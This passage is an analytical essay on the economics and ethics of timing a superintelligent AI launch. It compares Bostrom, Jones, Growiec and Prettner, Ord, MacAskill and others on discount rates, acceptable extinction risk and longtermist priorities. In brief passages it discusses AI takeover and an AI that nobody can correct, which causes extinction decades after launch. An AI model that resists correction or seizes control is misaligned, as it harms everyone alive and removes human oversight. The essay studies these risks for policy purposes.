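On the impersonal view, other people take the place of those who die, so the drawback of waiting is that better lives start later. If life afterwards is no better than life now, the planner should wait at every discount rate. If it is twice as good, the planner should wait when the discount rate δ is below about 1.2% and launch when it is higher. If it is ten times as good, the threshold is 0.6%. The threshold never falls below 0.54%, however good life becomes, because at lower rates a five-percentage-point lower chance of that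 future is always worse than a ten-year delay. An impersonal planner facing this choice and using the UK Treasury's 0.5% would therefore wait however good life afterwards would be.

Existing people don't all have the same interest either. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has a better than 99% chance of living another ten years. She can expect about 1,331 more years if everyone waits and 1,260 if they don't, so she should want to wait. An eighty-year-old with a 40% chance of living another ten years can expect only about 540 more years if everyone waits. Bostrom concludes that old, sick or poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch than young, comfortable people. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore favor an earlier launch.

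### Objections to counting only existing people

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom's decision to leave out future generations. Bostrom says that he adopts a person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" and complains that readers will see an argument for speed, while Bostrom can say he was only working out what one perspective implies. He also thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis before the impersonal one, which might come too late.

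Häggström's second complaint would apply even if only existing people counted. The model counts their interest in long and pleasant lives but ignores most of what else they want, such as a future for humanity after their own deaths. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, reasoning that grandparents who would wait for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who would hurry for their grandparents' sake. This reasoning leaves out anyone who cares about people not yet born.

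Even a modest concern for later generations changes the result. Suppose the risk is 10% and falls by a tenth of its value each year. On Bostrom's figures, existing people do best to launch immediately. If they were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations, they could wait 6.6 years, and the risk would fall to 5%. At the actual death rate, the same sacrifice would allow a much longer delay.

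The comparison with surgery also assumes that the patient has agreed to the operation. Häggström wants informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launches a superintelligent AI. He doubts that people would give it, and expects the average person to find it outrageous to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to be a thousand. A defender of speed could object that the people who would die during a delay haven't consented to it either, but waiting only withholds help from them, whereas launching would impose a new danger on everyone.

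Other critics object that Bostrom's averages hide how gains and losses are distributed. Bostrom says his probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that dies. Under his rule, it would then be acceptable to build an AI that gives 3% of people 1,400 more years each and kills the other 97%, because the average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42. The rule also treats death as the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch could leave people alive in permanent servitude, even someone who cared only about existing people should accept much less risk.

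There may also be safer ways to live longer. If ordinary medicine slowed ageing, existing people could wait longer for a safer launch of superintelligent AI. Bostrom argues that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting fifty years for AI would do existing people less harm than waiting ten does now. His main calculations don't include the chance of such a breakthrough, so they probably overstate the case for haste.

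Bostrom does not recommend an immediate launch, and he says that his results do not by themselves support any policy. He suggests developing the capability quickly and then pausing before using it widely ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He expects the risk to fall fastest just after the system exists, because safety researchers can learn much more from a finished system than from its predecessors. In most of his more detailed scenarios, the best pause at that stage lasts between a few months and a few years.

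He also models a series of safety tests. Each time researchers have cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. The best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to continue working on it if it keeps failing. A system with a 20% risk still passes four times out of five, so the tests can identify a very risky system but can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

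A badly designed pause could do harm, for instance by driving development into military programmes. It might also never end because, as Bostrom points out, the people with power over the launch may always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. Each successive group could make a reasonable choice for itself, yet together they could produce a result that few would have chosen in advance. The same problem can arise when each generation makes plans that favour its own contemporaries.

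### How much risk faster growth is worth

Superintelligent AI could make people richer as well as extend their lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept for greater wealth. In his simple model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction, and society chooses how long to use it. All the growth and risk arrive at once, and the survivors' consumption then stays constant for ever.

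The rate of pure time preference, δ, makes no difference to the choice in this model. Extinction destroys an endless stream of equal years, and growth improves the same stream, so δ multiplies the loss and the gain by the same factor, 1/δ. A planner with a δ of 0.1% should make the same choice as one with a δ of 5%.

The choice depends instead on the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about six for Americans today. Another year of AI is then worthwhile, because a 1% chance of losing something worth six years of consumption is an expected loss of 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%. As people get richer, extra consumption means less to them, so life becomes worth more in comparison. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

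How long people should accept the risk of AI growth depends on the curvature η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. If the yearly extinction risk is 1% and η is 1, they stop once they are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of 33%. With η at 2, they stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. With η at 3, the total risk is 2%. If the yearly risk is 2%, they should never start at any of these values of η, because the expected loss exceeds the gain from the beginning.

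In Jones's second model, AI poses a one-time existential risk at the start, then permanently raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk is 35% with η close to 1, 4.9% with η at 2 and 1.9% with η at 3. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, these figures rise to 57%, 29% and 27%. Extra wealth can add only a limited amount to the welfare of people who are already rich, but a longer life doesn't lose its value in the same way.

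In this model, δ matters again. Jones sets η to 2, considers an AI that immediately makes everyone infinitely rich, and then lowers δ by 1.45 percentage points. The highest acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% if AI does not affect death rates, because a more patient planner gives more weight to the future that could be lost, but it rises from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate.

The jump to 91% comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. After allowing for births and deaths, the patient planner discounts the future at 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, which makes the future with AI worth about eleven times as much. If people instead had fewer children and the population stayed the same size, one person living 200 years would replace two living 100 years each, and total welfare would be no higher. Jones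 shows that the effect can be large even if the population does not grow for ever. If the number of births per year is fixed, doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population once, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%, though this still depends on counting the extra people as a benefit.

### The same patience, two opposite answers

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine an AI that can do all economically valuable work. It takes over the main decisions in the economy, and growth rises from 1.75% to 30% a year. They calculate how large a risk of immediate extinction a hypothetical planner would accept in exchange for this growth. They also suppose that the AI is certain to destroy humanity at some later date, and calculate how far away that date must be for the same planner to prefer the boom to an endless future without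 AI. The table shows their results.

| Pure time preference δ | Immediate risk accepted, η = 1 | Earliest extinction accepted, η = 1 | Immediate risk accepted, η = 1.5 | Earliest extinction accepted, η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | 30 years | 0.28% | 118 years |
| 3% | 45% | 42 years | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 1% | 69% | 85 years | 0.22% | 613 years |
| 0.2% | 88% | 267 years | 0.08% | 3,567 years |

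With η at 1, lowering δ from 5% to 0.2% makes the planner much more willing to accept an immediate risk of extinction, but much more cautious about a later catastrophe. If humanity survives the immediate risk, it enjoys rapid growth forever, and its advantage over a world without AI increases every year. A patient planner gives more weight to later years, when that advantage is largest. If extinction is certain at a fixed date, no growth after that date can offset the loss of later generations, so the more the planner cares about them, the longer she wants to delay extinction.

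The case for accepting such a high risk depends on extraordinary growth lasting for centuries. At a δ of 0.2%, half of the weight the planner gives to future welfare falls more than 347 years from now. By then, growth of 30% a year would have multiplied consumption by about 10^45. If growth instead returned to 1.75% after a century, with the other assumptions unchanged, the planner would accept an immediate risk of 34% at a δ of 5%, 59% at 1% and 57% at 0.2%. As δ approached zero, the acceptable risk would also approach zero, because a single century of faster growth would matter less relative to an endless future.

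With η at 1.5, a more patient planner is more cautious about both whether and when to build superintelligent AI. At this value of η, welfare has an upper limit, and ordinary growth will eventually bring people close to it. A patient planner cares less than an impatient one about getting there sooner, and more about not losing the centuries that follow.

The acceptable risks in that column are tiny partly because of how Growiec and Prettner measure welfare. Their figures imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would have no value. With η at 1.5, people are within half a per cent of the maximum welfare that consumption can provide, so even unlimited wealth couldn't justify a 0.5% risk of extinction. The figures also imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. With Jones's value, the same calculation gives an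 acceptable risk of about 16% with δ at 5% and 4% with δ at 0.2%. A more patient planner still accepts less risk, but the acceptable risks are about fifty times higher.

Growiec and Prettner also consider the possibility that the AI starts with the right goals but causes extinction after fifty years because nobody can correct it. With δ at 5% and η at 1.5, the planner accepts about twelve times as much risk of this as of immediate extinction, but with δ at 0.2%, she accepts only slightly more. By a patient planner's standards, a company or government that discounts steeply would therefore give far too little attention to failures that appear decades after a successful launch.

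### Growing through a dangerous period

Patient people might also want faster growth because it could make humanity safer. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's model, richer societies put more into safety, so faster growth can shorten the time of perils and make long-run survival more likely, even if it raises the risk at first. He and Philip Trammell revised the model in a 2025 paper. As Growiec and Prettner describe the new version, society lowers the risk by consuming less of its output, and humanity can survive indefinitely only if the share it consumes shrinks towards zero fast enough.

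Suppose humanity will be safe once it is sixteen times richer, and faces a 0.2% risk of extinction each year until then. At 2% growth, the dangerous period lasts 139 years, and the chance of surviving it is 76%. At 4% growth, it lasts 69 years, and the chance of survival is 87%. If faster growth also raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, the chance would still be 81%. Faster growth stops improving the odds only if doubling the growth rate also doubles the yearly risk.

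The same reasoning supports building superintelligent AI early if it would protect us from other dangers. But each year of waiting removes only one year's worth of that protection, while launching too early may add a large risk all at once. By Toby Ord's estimates, the existential risk from everything except AI is roughly 7% over the next century, or about 0.07% a year. In the worked example, that risk would have to be about eight times higher before an impersonal planner who doesn't discount future welfare should launch now. If the danger from AI started at 10% and halved every ten years, the planner should wait about 33 years, until it had fallen to 1%.

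### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on developers to slow their progress to gain an extra year or two. Häggström had earlier grouped him with Bostrom as an advocate of speed. Amodei's proposed delay falls far short of the ban that some critics of AI want, and of the millions of years of delay that the 2003 essay could justify.

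Suppose launching immediately carries a 10% risk of extinction. The table shows how many percentage points a two-year delay would have to reduce that risk by to be worthwhile on different views.

| View | Fall in the risk needed |
|---|---|
| Existing people, δ = 0, Bostrom's death rate | 4.5 points |
| Existing people, δ = 0, actual death rate | 1.2 points |
| Impersonal, δ = 0, other dangers at 0.07% a year | 0.13 points |
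| Impersonal, δ = 0.5%, life twice as good | 0.4 points |
| Impersonal, δ = 3%, life no better | none |
| Impersonal, δ = 3%, life twice as good | 2.5 points |
| Impersonal, δ = 3%, life ten times as good | 4.9 points |

If safety work lowers the risk by 10% a year, a two-year delay would reduce it from 10% to 8.1%. That fall of 1.9 points is enough to justify the delay for existing people at the actual death rate, and far more than enough for an impersonal planner with a low δ, but not enough for an impatient planner who expects life to become much better. The most patient planner and the person who only wants a long life for herself can therefore support the same short delay, although they would disagree about a delay of thirty years.

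The timing of the two-year delay could matter more than its length. If Bostrom is right that researchers will learn most once they have the finished system, a year's delay at that point might halve the risk, which would be enough under every view in the table. A year of slower progress now might achieve much less and could make people less willing to pause later.

A single company may be unable to delay for even that year. Bostrom thinks the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals, so it would lose its lead before the delay was over. He suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the suspension, so capability could jump suddenly when development resumed. The falls in the table are net figures, so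 safety work would have to offset any such danger before it counted towards them.

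## Which aims for AI gain weight as the horizon lengthens

How a planner ranks aims for AI depends on how far ahead she looks. Developers who delayed a launch by two years would have to decide whether to work on making extinction less likely, stopping a small group from using AI to take power permanently, or improving the values the system will follow. The delay would also make patients wait longer for any cures the system might find.

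### The future as an area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the future as a curve. Its height is the value of what happens in a given year and its length is how long humanity lasts, so the area under it is the value of the whole future. Suppose a year is worth 1 today, and that this value rises in a straight line to 3 over two hundred years, then stays there until humanity ends ten thousand years from now. With δ at zero, this future is worth 29,800 years of welfare at today's level.

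An advancement brings progress forward. If humanity reached every point on the curve a year sooner, each of the next two hundred years would be better by 0.01, which adds 2 in total. After that the curve is flat, so being a year ahead makes no difference. A speed-up makes progress permanently faster, so that people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101. On this curve it also adds only about 2, because there is soon no progress left to speed up.

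Ord's other two changes raise the curve. A gain makes every year better by a fixed amount, as saving a species might, and an enhancement by a fixed percentage. He compares all four with reducing existential risk, which raises the chance that the curve continues. The table gives the value of each change in years of present welfare.

| Change | δ = 3% | δ = 0.1% | δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress comes a year sooner | 0.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
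| Progress comes a year sooner, and so does the end | 0.33 | 1.8 | −1 |
| Progress is 1% faster | 0.11 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Progress is 1% faster, and the end comes 99 years sooner | 0.11 | 1.7 | −295 |
| Every year is better by 0.01 | 0.33 | 10 | 100 |
| Every year is 1% better | 0.44 | 28 | 298 |
| The risk of immediate extinction falls by 0.1 percentage points | 0.04 | 2.8 | 30 |
| The end comes a century later | 0 | 0.01 | 300 |

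The sizes of these changes are invented, so the ranking within a column means little, but the effect of the discount rate doesn't depend on the sizes. As the rate falls from 3% to zero, the value of an advancement grows sixfold, while the value of reducing extinction risk grows about 670-fold. At 3%, bringing progress forward by a year is worth 7.5 times as much as removing 0.1 points of risk. The two are equal at about 0.16%, and at zero the advancement is worth a fifteenth as much as the risk reduction.

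An advancement of a whole year would also be very hard to achieve. Ord thinks it might take as much effort as everyone alive could put in over a year. He calculates that if humanity could last a million years, a one-year advancement would be roughly as valuable as improving our chance of surviving the near future by one part in a million, which seems much easier.

### When the end moves too

The value of bringing progress forward depends on what will eventually end humanity. If the cause is the Sun or an asteroid, the date is fixed, and advancing progress by a year replaces a year at today's level of welfare with an extra year at the final level. But if some future invention will kill everyone soon after its discovery, faster progress also brings that invention forward. Humanity then loses a year at today's level without gaining one at the final level. With δ at zero, this makes faster progress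 harmful as long as life today is worth living.

A planner who discounts may not mind if advancing progress also brings extinction forward. At either discount rate, 3% or 0.1%, the two kinds of advancement look the same in the table because the lost year is ten thousand years away. If extinction were only a century away, bringing everything forward by a year would lose 0.9 years of present welfare at 0.1% but still gain 0.2 at 3%. At 3%, she would accept bringing forward any extinction more than about sixty years away. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord calls this kind of argument for progress very troubling because it works only by neglecting the people alive when the end comes.

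He accepts that some kinds of progress could make humanity last longer, and he suggests that we might need to speed up moral and institutional progress while delaying some technology. The distinction matters for AI because a system that only helps chemists find drugs probably doesn't change when humanity ends, but faster progress towards superintelligence may also bring its dangers sooner.

Ord also points out that an improvement is permanent only if it would never have happened otherwise, a difficulty that affects gains and enhancements most. If AI finds a cure ten years before researchers would have, the added benefit lasts ten years, however long humanity survives. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it happen sooner. Preventing extinction meets this condition more easily, because the loss would be permanent.

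### Minimal and expansive longtermism

According to *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023), the usual argument for longtermism, even if every step is correct, shows only that philanthropists, some policymakers and people choosing careers should put significantly more resources into reducing a few technological dangers, such as those from AI and engineered diseases. Greaves and Tarsney call this minimal longtermism.

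Supporters of expansive longtermism go further. They think there are many other ways to greatly improve the far future, and that effects on the far future determine which option is better in nearly every decision. They think both claims would remain true for decades, even if more than half of world output already went to improving the far future.

Greaves and Tarsney doubt that most other long-term projects work as well as reducing technological risks. Faster economic growth may only bring a plateau sooner, as on the curve above, because extra income eventually does little for welfare and the Earth can support only so many people. Huge numbers of people have tried for thousands of years to change values and institutions, often in opposite directions, and there is no obvious reason for their successes to last. Any estimate of what another campaign would achieve is mostly guesswork.

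They allow some exceptions. A donor could invest money for later philanthropists to spend. Settling space sooner might also bring a permanent benefit, because the universe's expansion puts more galaxies out of reach every year. Some measures reduce technological risks indirectly, such as bringing health systems everywhere up to a minimum standard so that doctors notice new diseases early.

Most decisions don't offer such options. A transport minister, for example, can't move her budget to AI safety. A supporter of the expansive view could reply that even buying a cheaper breakfast leaves more money to save, which slightly raises economic growth and so changes the far future. Whether such a small effect outweighs the pleasure of a better breakfast depends on how large a future the planner counts and on whether faster growth is good in the long run, which Greaves and Tarsney consider unclear.

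The best amount to spend on prevention is just as sensitive to the horizon. In one example, the world spends 0.001% of its output on reducing existential risk, and each doubling of that spending does the same amount of good. Each doubling of consumption also does a constant amount of good. If an extra dollar for prevention does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to someone in extreme poverty, the best share of output to spend is about 0.25%. If it does 1,000 times as much good, the best share is 20%, and at 10,000 times it is 71%. If the benefit of prevention grows in proportion to the length of the future that counts, making the horizon a thousand times longer raises the best share from about 0.25% to 71%.

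Spending 71% could mean that most people work on safety and live on rice and beans. Greaves and Tarsney think such a society would probably collapse in a backlash. They find it somewhat more plausible that the cheap, direct measures would soon run out and that the next best ones would be good government and education, which people want anyway.

### Surviving and flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that longtermists have paid too little attention to how good the future will be if humanity survives. He supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century and that, if it does, the future will be 10% as good as the best we could feasibly reach. Removing all the risk would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much.

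The 10% figure reflects MacAskill's view that a world without today's obvious flaws could still be far worse than the best possible one. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against treating such a world as barren. Measured against the best possible world, a future could be wonderful for everyone in it and still score close to zero.

In Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill and Philip Trammell add that the worlds we save from extinction may be worse than average. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future 19% as good as the best possible, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future 1% as good as the best possible. If we prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, our world is 95% likely to be the badly run one. The future we save is worth 1.9% of the best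 possible on average, compared with the 10% we would have expected beforehand.

Their comparison depends heavily on defining the best feasible future as one better than 99.99% of the futures a planner considers possible. Suppose she thinks that one surviving future in a thousand would be a million times as good as all the others. The average surviving future is then worth about 0.1% of the best feasible one. With an 80% chance of survival, improving the future would have about 4,000 times the scale of preventing catastrophe, almost entirely because of that one-in-a-thousand possibility. Anyone wary of relying on small chances of vast value therefore has reason to doubt this ratio.

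Scale also doesn't measure what an extra year of work would achieve. MacAskill and Trammell guess that improving surviving futures has about 100 times the scale of preventing catastrophe, receives 10 to 100 times less attention, and is 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. If the last two cancel out, as they suggest, improving the future comes out 100 times better than preventing catastrophe. But they claim only that the two aims have roughly similar priority, because they are least sure how hard the work is. At the cautious end of their ranges, preventing catastrophe comes out about five times better.

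They expect slow progress for several reasons. A foundation can stockpile protective equipment on its own, but rules for sharing out distant star systems or protecting conscious AI systems would need many governments to agree. Some voters would oppose rules that leave them worse off. Much of the work may also be premature because more capable AI could later do it better, or it may come too late to influence the first superintelligent systems. But work on preventing AI takeover also seemed hopeless a decade ago, and dozens of organisations now do it.

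### Whether better values would last

The main objection to *Better Futures* is that the effects of improvements other than survival will fade over time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill replies that AI could remove the usual causes of change. Besides the lasting AI institutions discussed earlier, people might design their successors to share their values, or alter their own minds so that their values never change. Rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to become secure for another twenty, and then for forty. If star systems are easy to defend, whoever claims them first might keep them indefinitely.

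A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that designing new minds and altering old ones would make society less stable. That seems at least as likely if many groups do it in different ways. MacAskill's mechanisms work best when one group already controls the process, in which case the lasting values may well be bad. This makes preventing a permanent dictatorship a clearer aim than choosing the right values for everyone. Most people can agree that rulers nobody can remove are dangerous, even if they disagree about what a good future would contain.

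MacAskill also points out that an AI takeover wouldn't necessarily leave the future empty, because an AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation. Someone who thinks we can't judge which civilisations would be better therefore has no long-run reason to prevent a takeover, although they can still object to the deaths of everyone alive.

Other civilisations might replace ours even after an ordinary extinction. MacAskill thinks another species on Earth would probably develop a civilisation within hundreds of millions of years, and sees about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we didn't. If these civilisations would be as good as ours, preventing extinction could be worth about 75% less than it seems. But this matters only to a planner with an extremely long horizon, because a civilisation that arises in fifty million years gets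 essentially no weight at a δ of 0.1% or with a cut-off at ten thousand years.

### Aims for different horizons

The next table compares four hypothetical AI projects that cost the same. The population and its welfare stay at today's level for ten thousand years unless a project or a disaster changes them. Values are in days of the world's present welfare.

| Result of the project | δ = 3% | δ = 0.1% | δ = 0 |
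|---|---|---|---|
| A cure makes the world 0.1% better off for the next ten years | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| Extinction in twenty years becomes 0.01 points less likely | 0.7 | 36 | 364 |
| A permanent dictatorship in twenty years, which would halve welfare, becomes 0.01 points less likely | 0.3 | 18 | 182 |
| There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that better values make every year from 2226 onwards 10% better | 0.003 | 30 | 358 |

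The cure is worth nearly the same at every discount rate, and so is ending a present harm of the same size, such as fraud or discrimination by AI systems. A longer horizon makes other aims more valuable without making these less so. The cure is worth about five times as much as the extinction project at a 3% rate, but only a hundredth as much at zero.

Three aims therefore make sense at every horizon: reducing present harms, bringing benefits forward without also bringing danger forward, and preventing extinction in the next few decades. The last can be worth paying for even if future generations don't count, as Shulman and Thornley calculated. Preventing a dictatorship that could begin within decades also belongs here, since people alive now would live under it, but in the table most of the value of preventing it comes from the dictatorship's permanence.

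The case for improving values that will matter only after centuries depends on a long horizon. At a 3% discount rate, the project in the last row is worth about four minutes of the world's welfare. Someone who counts only existing people would value it only if AI extended those people's lives as far as Bostrom supposes. Even with δ at zero, the project loses its value if later generations would have adopted the same values anyway, or if the improvement fades within a few decades.

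Developers can do useful work of this kind without first settling what the best future is. They already choose which goals and values to give their systems, and MacAskill and Trammell think those choices could set precedents for more powerful systems. The two want developers to choose goals that would still lead to a good future if people lost control of the system. Rules that stop a small group from using military AI to stage a coup would protect people alive today and perhaps people in the year 5000. A planner with a short horizon has reason to support such rules, but little reason to fund research on who should own distant stars.
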